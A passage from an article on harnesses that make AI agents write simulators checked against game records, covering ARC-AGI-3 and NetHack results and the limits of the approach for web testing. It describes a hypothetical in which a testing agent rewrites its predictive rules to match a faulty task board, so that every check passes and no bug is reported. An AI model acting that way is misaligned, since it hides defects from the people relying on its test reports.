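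However, the harness does part of a tester's job for the model by stopping at a wrong prediction. That part is noticing that something is off, the first of Endsley's three levels. Two of the agents that tested Focalboard looked at an empty sidebar and failed to report it. They might have done better if they had first had to predict what the sidebar would contain. A score in Schema is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would notice a surprise unaided.

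Some models use this method without being told to. In Fox and colleagues' harness, which doesn't prompt them for a theory, Fable 5 wrote a simulator of one game and a script that replayed the whole record through it to check its predictions. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator of another game and searched it for routes more than 50 moves long. It won that game with a perfect score in all five attempts, whereas its average score without the saved record was 34.2%. A harness such as Schema may mainly get such models to do consistently what they would otherwise do only some of the time.

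### Predicting a web application or a witness

All the ARC-AGI-3 results in these comparisons come from public games, which ARC Prize intended as an easier demonstration set. The three models that Zeng and colleagues tested on them have official training cut-offs before the games came out, so memorization is unlikely to explain their results. But anyone building a harness can tune it on public games until it does well on them. Astra scored 99.9% on unpublished games using ARC Prize's own adapted harness, so that result doesn't show how well Schema would do on those games.

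The bigger doubt is whether the method works outside games. Because ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, a program can predict the next screen exactly. A web page may contain a clock, an advertisement or a message that another user has just posted, and much of its behaviour depends on a server that the tester can't see. An exact check would fail constantly. The agent could ignore unimportant differences, but it would have to decide which ones those are, and agents testing web applications have often got this wrong.

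Testing also differs from playing a game because a failed prediction may mean that the software is wrong. A game's rules are whatever the game does, so a failed prediction there must mean that the player's theory is wrong. Suppose an agent testing a task board expects that deleting a column will delete its cards, and then finds one of the cards with a blank status. In Schema, it could add a rule that deleting a column blanks the status of its cards. The program would pass every check from then on, even though the board is faulty, and the agent would have no bug to report. To find the bug, the agent would also need a theory of what the board should do, which it can't learn from the history.

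A human witness is even harder to simulate, because she may lie, misremember or answer the same question differently the second time. A detective can't rehearse thousands of interviews to find the best one. Rodionov says his experiments don't establish whether checked programs would help more or less in noisier, less structured settings.

A complete record may be useful in more settings than an exact simulator. Fox and colleagues also tested their harness on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game in which death is permanent. They had GPT-5.6 play sets of five games, each set with a fixed random seed. The saved record made a modest difference in the first game. By the fifth, the agent's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the record of its earlier games and 13.5% without it.
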